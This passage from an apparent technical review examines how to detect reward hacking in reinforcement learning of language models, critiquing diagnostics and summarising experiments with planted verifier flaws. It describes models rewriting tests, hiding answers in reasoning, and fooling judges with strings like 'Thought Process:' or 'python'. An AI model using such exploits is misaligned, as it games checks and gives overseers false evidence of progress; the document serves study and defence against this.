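When ρ is near 1, the training and held-out rewards approach their plateaus together, which the paper calls co-saturation. When ρ falls toward 0, the training reward is still climbing but the held-out reward has stalled, a pattern the paper calls the hacking signature.

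Suppose the fitted plateaus are 0.90 for training prompts and 0.80 for held-out prompts. Over 400 steps, the training reward rises from 0.50 to 0.70 and the held-out reward from 0.50 to 0.60. The training reward's distance from its plateau halves, from 0.40 to 0.20, so λ_train = ln 2/400 = 0.00173. The held-out reward's distance shrinks from 0.30 to 0.20, so λ_eval = ln 1.5/400 = 0.00101. The ratio ρ = λ_eval/λ_train is 0.58, so held-out progress is lagging behind training progress.

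Over 400 steps near the end of the same run, the training reward rises from 0.8800 to 0.8804 and the held-out reward from 0.77 to 0.78. λ_eval is still 0.00101, but λ_train has dropped to about 0.00005, so ρ jumps to 20. The jump comes from dividing by a number close to zero and doesn't reflect any important change in the model. Ghosh and colleagues saw such spikes late in the Nemotron and DeepSeek-7B runs and rightly dismissed them as artifacts.

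A companion plot shows normalized progress, u = (R − R₀)/(R∞ − R₀), on held-out prompts against normalized progress on training prompts. A run follows the diagonal when the two rewards saturate together and falls below it when held-out reward lags.

At group size 4, Nemotron and DeepSeek-7B showed the hacking signature in both plots. Their curves lay well below the diagonal, and ρ stayed below 1 throughout training. Qwen-1.5B at group size 16 showed the least sign of hacking, with ρ close to 1 over the middle 80% of training. Larger groups generally brought the two rewards closer together.

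Both plots depend on the fitted plateau of the held-out curve, which the data barely determined at group size 4. The held-out reward fits had R² values of only about 0.55–0.69 at that size, compared with 0.92–0.98 at group size 16. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the poor fits to sparse logging, which left too few points for a three-parameter fit. But the hacking signature uses the plateaus from those fits, so sparse logging could have produced some or all of the signature. Runs with larger groups also lasted more steps and so had more held-out measurements, which confounds the comparison between group sizes.

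The paper's tests on other benchmarks also suggest that hacking is unlikely. GSM-Plus is a robustness benchmark of word problems similar to those in GSM8K. The table shows the share of GSM-Plus problems that each model solved in one attempt.

| Model | Before training | After, G = 4 | After, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 25.6% | 40.3% (hacking signature) | 30.8% |
| Nemotron-4B | 9.1% | 19.5% (hacking signature) | 20.3% |
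| Qwen-1.5B | 33.5% | 34.8% | 36.5% (cleanest run) |

The two flagged configurations gained about 15 and 10 points, while the cleanest gained 3. DeepSeek-7B did much better with the flagged setting than with the other one, but slightly worse on MetaMathQA, another set of mathematics problems (70.3% against 73.1%). These gains do not rule out exploits, since a lucky guess with bad reasoning also passes an answer check. But Ghosh and colleagues identify no exploit in any run, so they have no known case of cheating to support the label "hacking signature".

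Even with perfect fits, the diagnostic could err in both directions because the held-out score uses the same verifier on new prompts. A gap between the training and held-out scores can come from overfitting, which would have driven ρ toward zero in Chen and colleagues' long run on MATH without any cheating. The GSM8K runs went through their problems twice, so those models could also have memorized some of the answers.

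An exploit that also works on new prompts, like the padded explanations in Arunkumar and colleagues' access-control task, leaves no gap.

Normalization also hides the size and direction of changes in reward. Suppose the training reward rises from 0.50 to 0.90 and the held-out reward from 0.50 to 0.55, both at the same relative speed. Each curve completes the same fraction of its own fitted gain at every step, so the run follows the diagonal with ρ = 1 despite a final gap of 35 points. The first plot can also miss a decline. If the held-out reward falls to a lower plateau, R − R₀ and R∞ − R₀ are both negative, so normalized progress still rises from 0 to 1. Plotting the raw rewards beside the normalized ones would reveal both problems.

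The ratio is also a poor guide to when a problem began, because each value is an average over a moving window that covers 45% of the held-out record.

### Reward spread and unanimous groups

A flat reward curve can mean that training has reached its resting point or that the verifier no longer provides a learning signal. To tell these apart, Ghosh and colleagues plot the within-group reward variance divided by group size, σ²/G, which sets the strength of the noise in their model. They also plot the fraction of groups in which every response gets the same reward. In a healthy run, they expect σ²/G to stay steady and this fraction to be low.

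Early in training, almost every prompt gave a usable signal. The unanimous fraction then grew, most visibly for DeepSeek-7B, where a substantial share of prompts eventually gave no signal. Ghosh and colleagues interpreted this as mode collapse, in which the policy commits to a small set of responses. Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta had explained the same change as more benign. In their account, the variance within groups shrinks and learning levels off as the policy comes to produce mostly high-reward responses.

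Both accounts are plausible, and the unanimous fraction is hard to judge without the pass rate. If a policy passes each prompt 90% of the time, 66% of groups of four will be unanimous by chance, but only 19% of groups of sixteen. A fraction well above what the mean reward implies would be a useful warning, because it would show that the policy nearly always passes some prompts and nearly always fails others.

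Ghosh and colleagues' rule for comparing group sizes contains an arithmetic slip. They expect the σ²/G curves for groups of 4 and 16 to overlap if σ does not depend on group size, but dividing the same σ² by 4 and by 16 gives curves a factor of four apart. They observed a gap and took it as a sign that σ depends on group size in a way their model misses, though some gap should appear even when the model is right.

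Sampling adds a smaller difference. For a policy that passes half the time, the average standard deviation within a group is 0.40 for groups of four and 0.48 for groups of sixteen. Comparing σ itself, after correcting for this effect, would be a fairer test.

It is also unclear whether the plotted σ measures the spread within groups. The paper calls the metric reward_std, Hugging Face's current name for the standard deviation over the full batch. If the experiment used that definition, a policy could stop varying its answers without changing the curve much. The unanimous fraction does not have this problem.

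### Entropy together with KL

If the policy narrows to a few responses, the mean-field assumption can fail even while the reward rises smoothly. Ghosh and colleagues look for this by tracking both policy entropy and the KL to the reference. They call a rise in KL with stable entropy a benign shift, whereas a rise in KL with falling entropy means the policy has both moved and narrowed.

The timing of a fall in entropy also matters. They consider it fairly harmless after the reward has leveled off, because the policy has already converged. They treat an earlier fall as a warning, because the policy is losing variety while it still has something to learn.

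Entropy fell and KL rose in every run, so the combination alone did not distinguish healthy runs from unhealthy ones. DeepSeek-7B moved farthest from its reference model and lost correspondingly more entropy, Qwen-1.5B changed least, and Nemotron was in between. The paper sets no threshold for excessive narrowing.

The benchmark scores show little sign that the narrowing harmed DeepSeek-7B. If the model had lost useful alternatives, it should have solved a smaller share of problems within five attempts. On GSM-Plus this share rose from 49.3% to 60.5% at group size 4 and to 52.2% at group size 16. On the 99 problems from NuminaMath, a harder collection, it fell from 30.3% to 28.8% at group size 16, a difference of one or two problems. Convergence explains these results at least as well as exploration failure does.

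"Benign" here means only that the expected reward still summarizes the policy adequately. A switch from solving problems to using an equally varied set of exploits would also count as benign.

The timing rule seems more useful because it at least tests whether the policy narrowed before learning slowed. However, it does not distinguish a premature plateau from a real one, because entropy and reward may level off together if the policy settles early on mediocre responses.

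### The stability threshold

The last diagnostic concerns updates that are too large or too outdated. In the oscillator, damping becomes negative when

KηK_ref > 1 − μ.

Beyond this threshold, a small disturbance should grow instead of dying out. A stronger pull toward the resting point, a higher learning rate, a longer delay or more momentum brings training closer to the threshold.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the threshold in a bandit with one prompt and eight possible responses, each with a fixed, non-binary reward. They computed the updates exactly, without sampling noise. They measured K = 0.12 in a separate, stable run. With η = 0.30 and μ = 0.80, the formula gives a threshold of 0.20/(0.12 × 0.30), or about 5.6 steps of delay. The reward approached its final value smoothly at short delays, overshot once at longer delays, and oscillated repeatedly at the longest.

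They also varied the learning rate and the delay together. The boundary between smooth and oscillating runs followed the predicted form, with KηK_ref roughly constant along it. At low learning rates and long delays, the boundary lay almost on the threshold line.

This agreement is encouraging but imperfect. The formula marks where oscillations should start to grow, while the measured boundary marks where they first appear. The model has a separate formula for their first appearance, but it predicted oscillations at lower learning rates than the experiment showed. The derivation also assumes that the delay is short compared with the time the reward takes to settle, but the two are equal at the threshold. Finally, the bandit's reward never diverged, because an average cannot leave the range of the available rewards. The reward curve of such a run would instead show persistent oscillation.

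None of the language-model runs tested the threshold. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and momentum of 0.9, the product K × K_ref would have to exceed 10,000 to cross it. That figure is a rough guide, because Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales each parameter's step, which the oscillator model leaves out. The gradients stayed bounded in all the runs, as expected at such a small learning rate.

As a second warning sign, Ghosh and colleagues logged the largest importance ratio in each batch. They define the importance ratio as a response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older policy that generated it. The maximum settled between about 2.3 and 2.9, which they attribute to the delay between the two policies.

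The logged metric may instead measure the sampler–trainer mismatch, which can be large even with no delay. Its name matches a metric in Hugging Face's trainer, and Hugging Face's *Paper Index* describes the ratio used there as the training program's probability divided by the generating program's, at the same parameters. The trainer's code, *grpo_trainer.py*, keeps this ratio separate from the one that measures how the policy has changed since the responses were generated. That second ratio is exactly 1 when each batch is used for a single update.

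By default, the trainer also discards responses whose mismatch ratio exceeds 3.0. If the experiment used this trainer with its defaults, a maximum ratio that stays just below 3 could reflect the cutoff and would be poor evidence of stability. Logging the ratio before the cutoff, along with the share of responses the cutoff removes, would help check this.

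## Experiments with known exploits: training reward against a held-out verifier

Ghosh and colleagues had no confirmed case of cheating to test their hacking signature on. Other groups have created such cases, either by planting a flaw in the training verifier or by pairing a flawed verifier with a more accurate one. They then track the gap, which is the training reward minus the held-out score.

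### Shapes of the gap

Gupta and Joshi distinguish three patterns. In a plateau, the true reward stalls while the training reward keeps rising. In a divergence, the true reward falls while the training reward rises. In a rebound, the policy's early attempts to exploit the reward fail, it returns to legitimate attempts at the task, and its later exploits succeed.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) is a testbed for measuring such gaps. The model works on an arithmetic puzzle in one file, and a second file contains the test. Because the model can edit both files, it can make the test pass without solving the puzzle. An exact check of the arithmetic supplies the true reward, and a response counts as a hack if it passes the test but fails this check.

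Gupta and Joshi report that, on this testbed, true reward plateaued for some models that learned to hack and fell for others. Six models first learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacks. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Two of the eight models that skipped this stage also learned to hack, but their true reward leveled off.

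*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained two small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. Early in training, the models often rewrote the tests, but their solutions failed even the rewritten versions. Since this earned little reward, they went back to attempting the problems, most of which were too hard for them. Gupta and Joshi report that hacking then rebounded, and this time it succeeded. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up hacking in 99.9% of its responses and solving 1.2% of the problems.

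A held-out verifier would not have revealed the attempted hacks in the first phase, because a failed hack scores badly with both verifiers. Counting the responses that tampered with the tests would have revealed them, but an engineer who saw that count fall in the middle phase might have wrongly concluded that the problem had gone away.

### Why one exploit stalls learning and another destroys it

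Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, introduced verifier flaws one at a time and compared the results. The model's task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so an exact verifier could score every response. One flawed verifier accepted any response containing the word "python", another accepted any response containing "Certainly", and a third accepted any answer within 10% of the correct one.

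They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using new problems at every step. They then sampled 16 responses from each model to each of 500 further problems. In the table, pass@1 is the percentage of responses that were correct, and pass@16 is the percentage of problems with at least one correct response.

| Training verifier | Qwen pass@1 | Qwen pass@16 | OLMo pass@1 | OLMo pass@16 |
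|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 86.2 | 16.2 | 75.8 |
| Exact | 85.6 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 96.2 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 89.2 | 87.4 | 92.8 |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2 | 87.4 | 54.3 | 70.4 |
| Accepts "Certainly" | 64.3 | 90.0 | 54.3 | 82.6 |
| Accepts "python" | 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 21.2 |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random cost Qwen about 3 points. Accepting "python" cost it 85.

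Under the "python" verifier, the models wrote code-like text followed by an invented output instead of doing the arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues call this a collapse, meaning that the true score falls even though the training reward may be near its maximum. Under the "Certainly" verifier, the models opened with the rewarded word and then usually solved the problem correctly. Once nearly every response contains the word, nearly every response earns full reward, so there is little left to learn from. Qwen's pass@16 of 90.0% suggests that it could still solve the problems, but training had stopped making the correct answer more reliable.

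To predict which outcome a trigger will produce, Egashira and colleagues define its conditional advantage. They take the responses that contain the trigger, compute their advantages using the exact verifier, and average them. A positive value means that responses with the trigger tend to be correct more often than the others. They then trained about 60 models, each with a different three-token phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

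| Rewarded phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

The most damaging phrases were common and correlated with wrong answers. Rewarding "reason step by" produced a model that repeated the prompt over and over. Rare phrases that correlated with wrong answers did little harm, because training for correct answers made them rarer still. Rare phrases that correlated with correct answers became more common as those answers did, and led to a plateau.

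Models also learn an exploit only if it earns more reward than legitimate solutions. When the "python" flaw operated only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models did not exploit it, and their learning curves were close to those under the exact verifier. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity comes from the exact verifier and does not depend on how often the flaw operates.

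A simpler explanation is that the exploit earns more than solving problems without it only when the flaw always works. A policy that always writes "python" and never solves a problem earns 1.0, 0.8 or 0.5 on average, depending on how often the flaw works, while a Qwen policy that doesn't use the exploit can reach about 0.86. This doesn't explain why a policy that starts at 20% accuracy doesn't move toward the exploit early on, when even 0.5 would be an improvement. Qwen did start to collapse in the 80% run, and recovered only after about step 100.

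The verifier's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near-correct answers that a verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the correct value. The new verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the trained models did worse, probably because the reward now pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate. The "python" flaw had no effect on an instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote the word.

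The main pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. However, one plateau in the true score turned into a slight decline around step 200, so such plateaus may not last.

### What a widening gap means

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used a weak verifier but did not teach the model how to exploit it. Each task describes several trains and labels them eastbound or westbound. The model must find a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The weak verifier checks only whether the answer labels these trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing each train's label (train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound, and so on).

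Helff and colleagues' stricter verifier renames the trains and cars and applies the same answer again, so a rule about red cars still works but a list of names fails. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model against each verifier for about 500 steps and logged both scores, each out of 10.

In the run trained on the weak verifier, the two scores rose together until around step 250. The weak verifier's score then kept climbing while the strict verifier's score leveled off, and by step 500 the gap between them was about 3.5 points. In the run trained on the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

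This evidence is unusually clean because both verifiers scored the same answers on logically identical tasks, so a change in difficulty cannot explain the gap. The control run also shows that the strict verifier does not give lower scores to good answers. But there was only one run of each kind, and renaming catches only shortcuts that depend on names. A useless rule that listed each eastbound train's exact combination of colors and loads could pass both verifiers.

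Few open-ended tasks have a check this precise, so *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used a panel of three leading models as judges to assess training runs with a weak and a strong verifier. Each medical or scientific question came with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Every 25 steps, the experimenters took the criteria that the training verifier had newly credited and measured the share, weighted by the rubric, that all three judges rejected.

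Under the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the policy had 14 or 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the medical share under the weak verifier still started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The shape of the gap depended on the held-out scorer. The weakly supervised medical run plateaued on the panel's scores. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the same run peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, a divergence rather than a plateau. The run with the strong verifier was still improving on HealthBench at its last checkpoint. A team using only the panel would have seen that further training was no longer helping, but might have missed that it was making the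 model worse.

The same experiment tested a signal that takes less compute, the self-internalization gap. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the gap is how much less likely those responses would be without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. Across four runs, the signal's correlation with the panel's reward was 0.91 to 0.97, and the signal peaked within 100 steps of that reward. The training reward, by contrast, peaked at or near the end of every run. Moya and colleagues' impossibility result means that such a signal cannot work in every case, but in these runs it would have been a useful cue to stop and check.

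A gap can also exist without doing much harm. In Zhang's experiment, MBPP's weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Zhang also trained models on the same 250 tasks, with the same five random seeds, but using a much larger generated set of tests. On held-out tasks, these models scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained with the weak tests, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. Models trained with either set improved on the starting model.

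The wrong programs that earned reward looked like ordinary mistakes, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. The share of these programs had not grown after 800 steps. The weak tests therefore made the model look better than it was, but it showed no sign of learning to exploit them. These results cover models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model or a longer run might behave differently.

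Li and colleagues describe one account in which this kind of training is robust to wrongly accepted answers and any hacking comes from the base model, and another in which training amplifies hacking. The experiments above suggest that both can be right, depending on how well an exploit transfers between prompts. Writing "python" earned full reward on every arithmetic problem, so each success reinforced behavior that worked on all the others. A wrong program that passes three weak tests on one task usually earns no reward on the next. Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment showed a similar contrast between wrong answers shared across prompts and those specific to one prompt.

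The gap between training reward and held-out accuracy narrows as the policy improves if the training verifier's errors are random. For example, if the verifier accepts half of all wrong answers at random, the gap is 40 points for a policy with 20% accuracy and 9 points for one with 82% accuracy.

### When exploitation begins

The point where two curves separate depends partly on how onset is defined. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, define it as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses are hacks. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, use a much lower threshold. They track the share of responses that use a particular exploit and fool the judge despite being wrong. They date onset to the first of two consecutive evaluations at which this share is at least 5 percentage points above its starting value.

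These rules can date the start of hacking to very different steps in the same run. Suppose 1% of responses are exploits at the start and the odds of an exploit double every 20 steps. The share passes 6% around step 53 and 50% around step 133. The higher threshold is less sensitive to noise, but half of the policy's responses are already exploits by the time a run reaches it.

Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs under 33 training recipes, using programming problems and Qwen models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the exploit was to supply a rigged test function; in the others, the model could write the expected outputs of the visible examples directly into its code. The researchers counted any response with a rigged test as a hack, even if the trick failed or the solution was correct, so the hacking rate could rise before the gap between the training reward and the held-out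 verifier's score grew equally large.

The onset of hacking varied widely between runs of the same recipe. For eight recipes, Deng and colleagues ran ten seeds each, split them at random into two groups of five, and used the median onset of one group to predict that of the other. The average error was 23.5%, and it reached 44.5% for a recipe that placed the prompts most prone to hacking last. The average probably understates the variation, because one recipe, with a lower learning rate, has an error of exactly zero. Its runs most likely never reached onset, in which case the rule assigns them the final step. Without that recipe, the average is 27%. A single run without hacking is therefore weak evidence that a recipe is safe for that many steps.

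Some policies that hacked more before training took longer to reach onset, so the initial hacking rate did not determine when onset came either. Sampling more responses per prompt and putting easy problems first each tended to make onset earlier. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the median onset for the larger one. Its average error was 11.3%, about half that of predicting from five real runs of the same recipe. They also used the simulator to choose four problem orderings, for which onset came 96.6% later on average than for four standard orderings.

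Lyu and colleagues had more success predicting which exploit a policy would adopt first. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with language models as judges. Some judges accepted answers such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 such patterns, the researchers measured how often the starting policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying these two rates by the 256 responses in a training step gives the pattern's exposure, the expected number of rewarded exploits per step.

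Twelve of the 36 main runs developed an exploit, and in all twelve the first exploit to appear was the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often appeared first in only six of them. The time to onset was also roughly inversely proportional to exposure. Exploits began after a pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards.

The two results are compatible. Lyu and colleagues compared patterns within the same training setup, and their exposure measure counts only exploits that the judge would reward. Deng and colleagues varied the model and the recipe, and their initial rate includes failed attempts.

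However, Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned their model to use these exploits more often, because the original model rarely produced them. Control runs without this fine-tuning showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. In seven of twelve matched pairs of runs, an exploit took hold on the hard set but not on the easy one. This may be because GRPO reinforces rare successes more strongly. An accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much advantage on the hard set as on the easy one. The two sets also came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

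A policy can switch to an exploit almost immediately after finding it. In a small arithmetic experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the checker also accepted the number obtained by treating every minus sign as a plus. At first the model did not find this flaw. The experimenter then printed the wrong number in the prompt as a hint, showed an example of copying it, and made the problems longer. True accuracy fell from 64% to zero in about five steps. An evaluation every 100 steps, like Ghosh and colleagues', could have missed the whole transition.

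The same experiment tested whether the model's internal activations could give an earlier warning. A probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations, separated hacked from honest responses with a score of 0.998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Before the model began writing, the probe scored only 0.565. Checking whether the answer matched the hint separated the responses without error. When the checker also required the model to show its working, the model did not adopt the exploit and true accuracy rose from 78% to 91%.

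The experiment used one small model, one seed, and an exploit that was easy to recognize. Still, when the true answer is easy to compute, comparing it with the output seems more worthwhile than probing the model. A probe would be more useful on tasks that lack such a check, but this experiment did not test any.

### When the held-out verifier misleads

Exact checks of arithmetic leave little doubt about the true score. When the held-out verifier is another language model, its mistakes can hide a gap between the training reward and the verifier's score, create a false one, or change how the gap appears to develop over training.

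The earlier estimate that nine judges are worth about two independent votes comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of any two of them. The number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18,

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole set of about a thousand.

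In the rubric experiment, a credit counted as wrong only if all three judges rejected it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* points out that this rule makes the reported shares conservative. The rule also misses any exploit that fools even one judge.

Training can make such exploits more common. Gupta and Joshi describe policies trained against reasoning models as judges. The policies' outputs also fooled the "gold" judge, whose score was supposed to be trustworthy, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. In such a run, the training reward and the gold score both rise, which looks like evidence of real improvement.

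The two scorers can also share a flawed definition of quality. In the rubric experiment, the strong training verifier and the panel used the same criteria, and their scores rose together. But Gupta and Joshi report that judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% of prompts. The trained responses covered more of the listed points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A more accurate judge would still have missed these problems if it used the same rubric.

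Some gaps come from the stricter scorer's own errors. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) notes that code can pass the weak tests and fail the strict ones for reasons unrelated to cheating. It therefore counts a submission as a confirmed hack only if the code also contains a known cheating mechanism, such as a forced exit code. This reduces false alarms but misses any mechanism not already known. Zhang instead inspected all 2,821 disputed programs from one model's runs and found, as noted earlier, that only about half were wrong.

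The held-out verifier's accuracy can also drift during a run. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reported the fall from 68% to 17% in the share of wrong answers caught, mentioned earlier, and found the same trend with different verification prompts and with a 235-billion-parameter model. If wrong answers that the training verifier accepts make up a steady 40% of a policy's responses, the same fall in the held-out verifier's catch rate during training would shrink the visible gap from 27 points to 7 with no change in the true error rate.

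That evidence compares different models rather than following one policy through training, so the size of the drift within a run is unknown. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the verifier's error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. A set of labeled responses collected before training would not show whether the verifier still catches the mistakes the policy makes later.

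## Experiments with known exploits: entropy, response length and reward spread

Experiments suggest that the exploits models learn in practice don't tend to leave the same mark on entropy, response length or reward spread. Some exploits cut responses to a few words, others leave the text almost unchanged, and one verifier flaw produced both results in models of different sizes. The proof by Moya and colleagues rules out a mark that appears in every case, but not one that is merely common. A common mark would be convenient because most runs already log these metrics, while a held-out verifier takes work to build and makes its own mistakes.

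### Fixed strings and short triggers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a run in which the policy ended up giving the same response to almost every question. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,000 questions, using a 72-billion-parameter model as a judge to compare each response to a reference answer. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence from the reference policy rose sharply. On 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of the trained model's responses contained only the words "Thought Process:". The judge accepted about 90% of these responses.

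This exploit is obvious in the length trace but might not be in the entropy trace. If Zhao and colleagues sampled these responses as in training, the response frequencies imply at most about 0.3 nats of uncertainty for a whole response, compared with 30 nats for an ordinary response of 300 tokens at 0.1 nats each. But the log records average entropy per token, and "Thought Process:" is only about four tokens long, including its end marker. The log could therefore show up to 0.08 nats per token, which would not look alarming by itself.

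A drop in response length can also be an early warning. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a model trained on a single problem earned high reward for bare final answers. Its average response fell from 510.7 tokens to 45.7 by step 58, with most of the drop in the first 20 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell later, from 65.0% to 48.4%.

A large change in length does not always mean an exploit, though. *Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with different sets of rewards. With one set, responses became very short and the reward for writing an integer spiked as the model learned to produce little except digits, which looks like an exploit. With another set, responses grew to the token limit, but none of the rewards rose. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that rewards based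 on the model's own confidence can also end in either very short or maximum-length responses.

An exploit that needs only one word barely changes entropy or response length. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) added a bonus of half a standard deviation to the reward whenever a response contained the word "absolutely", and the models eventually used it in nearly every response. If this makes one token in a 500-token response certain, and that token's entropy was previously 0.3 nats, average entropy falls by 0.0006 nats, which is too little to see on a plot. Counting how often the word appears would reveal the exploit, but only to someone who already suspected that word.

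*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* tested two triggers of this kind. In mathematics, the verifier accepted any negative number, and models learned to write normal reasoning and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. In programming, it accepted any program containing the keyword "else". Larger models kept writing out their reasoning and padded their programs with "else" branches, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped reasoning altogether. Whether responses get longer or shorter thus depends on the model as well as on the flaw.

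### The longest-increasing-subsequence experiment

Changing the reward slightly can also remove the warning signs without fixing the problem. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, showed this on a puzzle with an exact solution. The model must find the longest strictly increasing subsequence in a numbered list of values, keeping the original order, and report its rows and length. For the values 797, 476, 335, 452 and 606, the solution is rows 3, 4 and 5, with a length of 3.

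Alam and Rastogi generated puzzles of 5 to 16 rows, each with only one best subsequence, and used different list lengths for training and testing. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 120 updates, with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. One reward checked only the reported length. A second weighted that check at 90% and the format, which included a reasoning section, at 10%. Neither checked whether the rows were right, so a model could earn most or all of the reward by guessing a small whole number.

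| | Before training | Length check only | Length check and format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | – | Collapsed within a few updates | Stayed near the starting level |
| Policy entropy | – | Fell sharply | Stayed higher |
| Variation in the reported number explained by simple features | None | 74% | 87% |
| Average error of that prediction | 2.75 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The two runs would look very different on a dashboard, but they reached similar accuracy on the length and the rows. Both models reported the length more consistently than the starting model but remained poor at finding the rows. The model trained with the format bonus still appeared to reason, since nearly all of its responses contained Python code, compared with 35.1% before training, but it did not work through the code to get its answer.

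To look for shortcuts, Alam and Rastogi trained a separate statistical model to predict the reported number from features of the list, such as the spread of the values, the longest unbroken rise and the results of crude search methods. The predictions worked well after the policies were trained but not at all before, which suggests that both policies had learned rules based on such features.

This is not strong evidence of shortcuts, because some of the crude search methods come close to the true answer, so a perfect solver's answers would also be predictable. Alam and Rastogi also trained models with a reward for the correct rows. The simple features explained 78% of the variation in one such model's answers, even though its most common list of rows was right on 42% of test puzzles, compared with about 8% without a reward for rows. Stronger evidence of a shortcut is that the length became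 more reliable while the rows did not. Even so, two policies with similar scores could be using different shortcuts.

The flaw in the reward did not always lead to a shortcut. Alam and Rastogi also trained the model to choose the largest set of activities that don't overlap in time, again rewarding it only for reporting the right number of activities. After training, the model's most common list was right 34% of the time, up from 0.4%, so learning to report the right number also improved the schedules.

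An experiment with a different reward on the scheduling task shows why early detection matters. Alam and Rastogi rewarded the model for sorting the activities by finish time, the first step of the usual solution. The model submitted the sorted list as its schedule, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. When they switched after 10 updates to rewarding the correct number, the model recovered. After 30 updates, the same switch no longer improved accuracy, even on the training problems.

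### How early a truncated response earns its reward

Length misses an exploit when the model keeps writing reasoning it no longer needs. TRACE, the truncation method from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, targets this case. It works as follows:

1. Cut the reasoning at several points, each a percentage of its full length.
2. At each cut, add the markers that end the reasoning and force the model to answer.
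3. Score these early answers with the training verifier. In mathematics, the experimenters sampled five answers per cut and averaged their rewards.
4. Plot the average reward against the percentage of reasoning kept. The area under this curve is the TRACE score.

Suppose two responses each contain 600 tokens of reasoning. The first earns no reward until 80% of its reasoning is in place and full reward after that, so its score is 0.2. The second earns full reward from the 10% mark, so its score is 0.9. Although the responses are equally long, the second hardly needed its reasoning to earn the reward.

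In the main test, the experimenters hid the correct answer in the prompt as a problem number. One problem, about the most carrots a horse could earn on a chessboard, was numbered 0. The trained model worked out a net gain of 2 carrots, then added a sentence about rent and answered 0. A 3-billion-parameter model's TRACE score rose sharply once it began using the hidden answers, but stayed flat when the same model trained without them. With GRPO instead of the original algorithm, the score fell in the run without hidden answers, which widened the gap. Reasoning length and KL divergence from the reference model changed similarly in both runs.

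A real run has no matching exploit-free run for comparison, so TRACE uses the starting policy's average score as its threshold and flags responses that score higher. On the hidden-answer task in mathematics, its F1 score, which combines missed hacks and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, approached 1.0. A 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning leveled off near 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6, and a 32-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning scored below 0.1. TRACE also worked when only a quarter of the training problems contained a hidden answer. When responses were sorted into two groups by score, a language model asked to compare the groups correctly identified the problem numbers as the leak.

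The experimenters also tried an exploit that takes more reasoning, disguising the hidden answer as a calculation, such as 3×3+3 for 12. Models took longer to exploit it but still reached nearly full reward. The models also had to write the calculation down, which made the exploit easier to spot by reading their responses. Reading responses may therefore detect exploits best where TRACE's assumption that cheating takes less reasoning is weakest.

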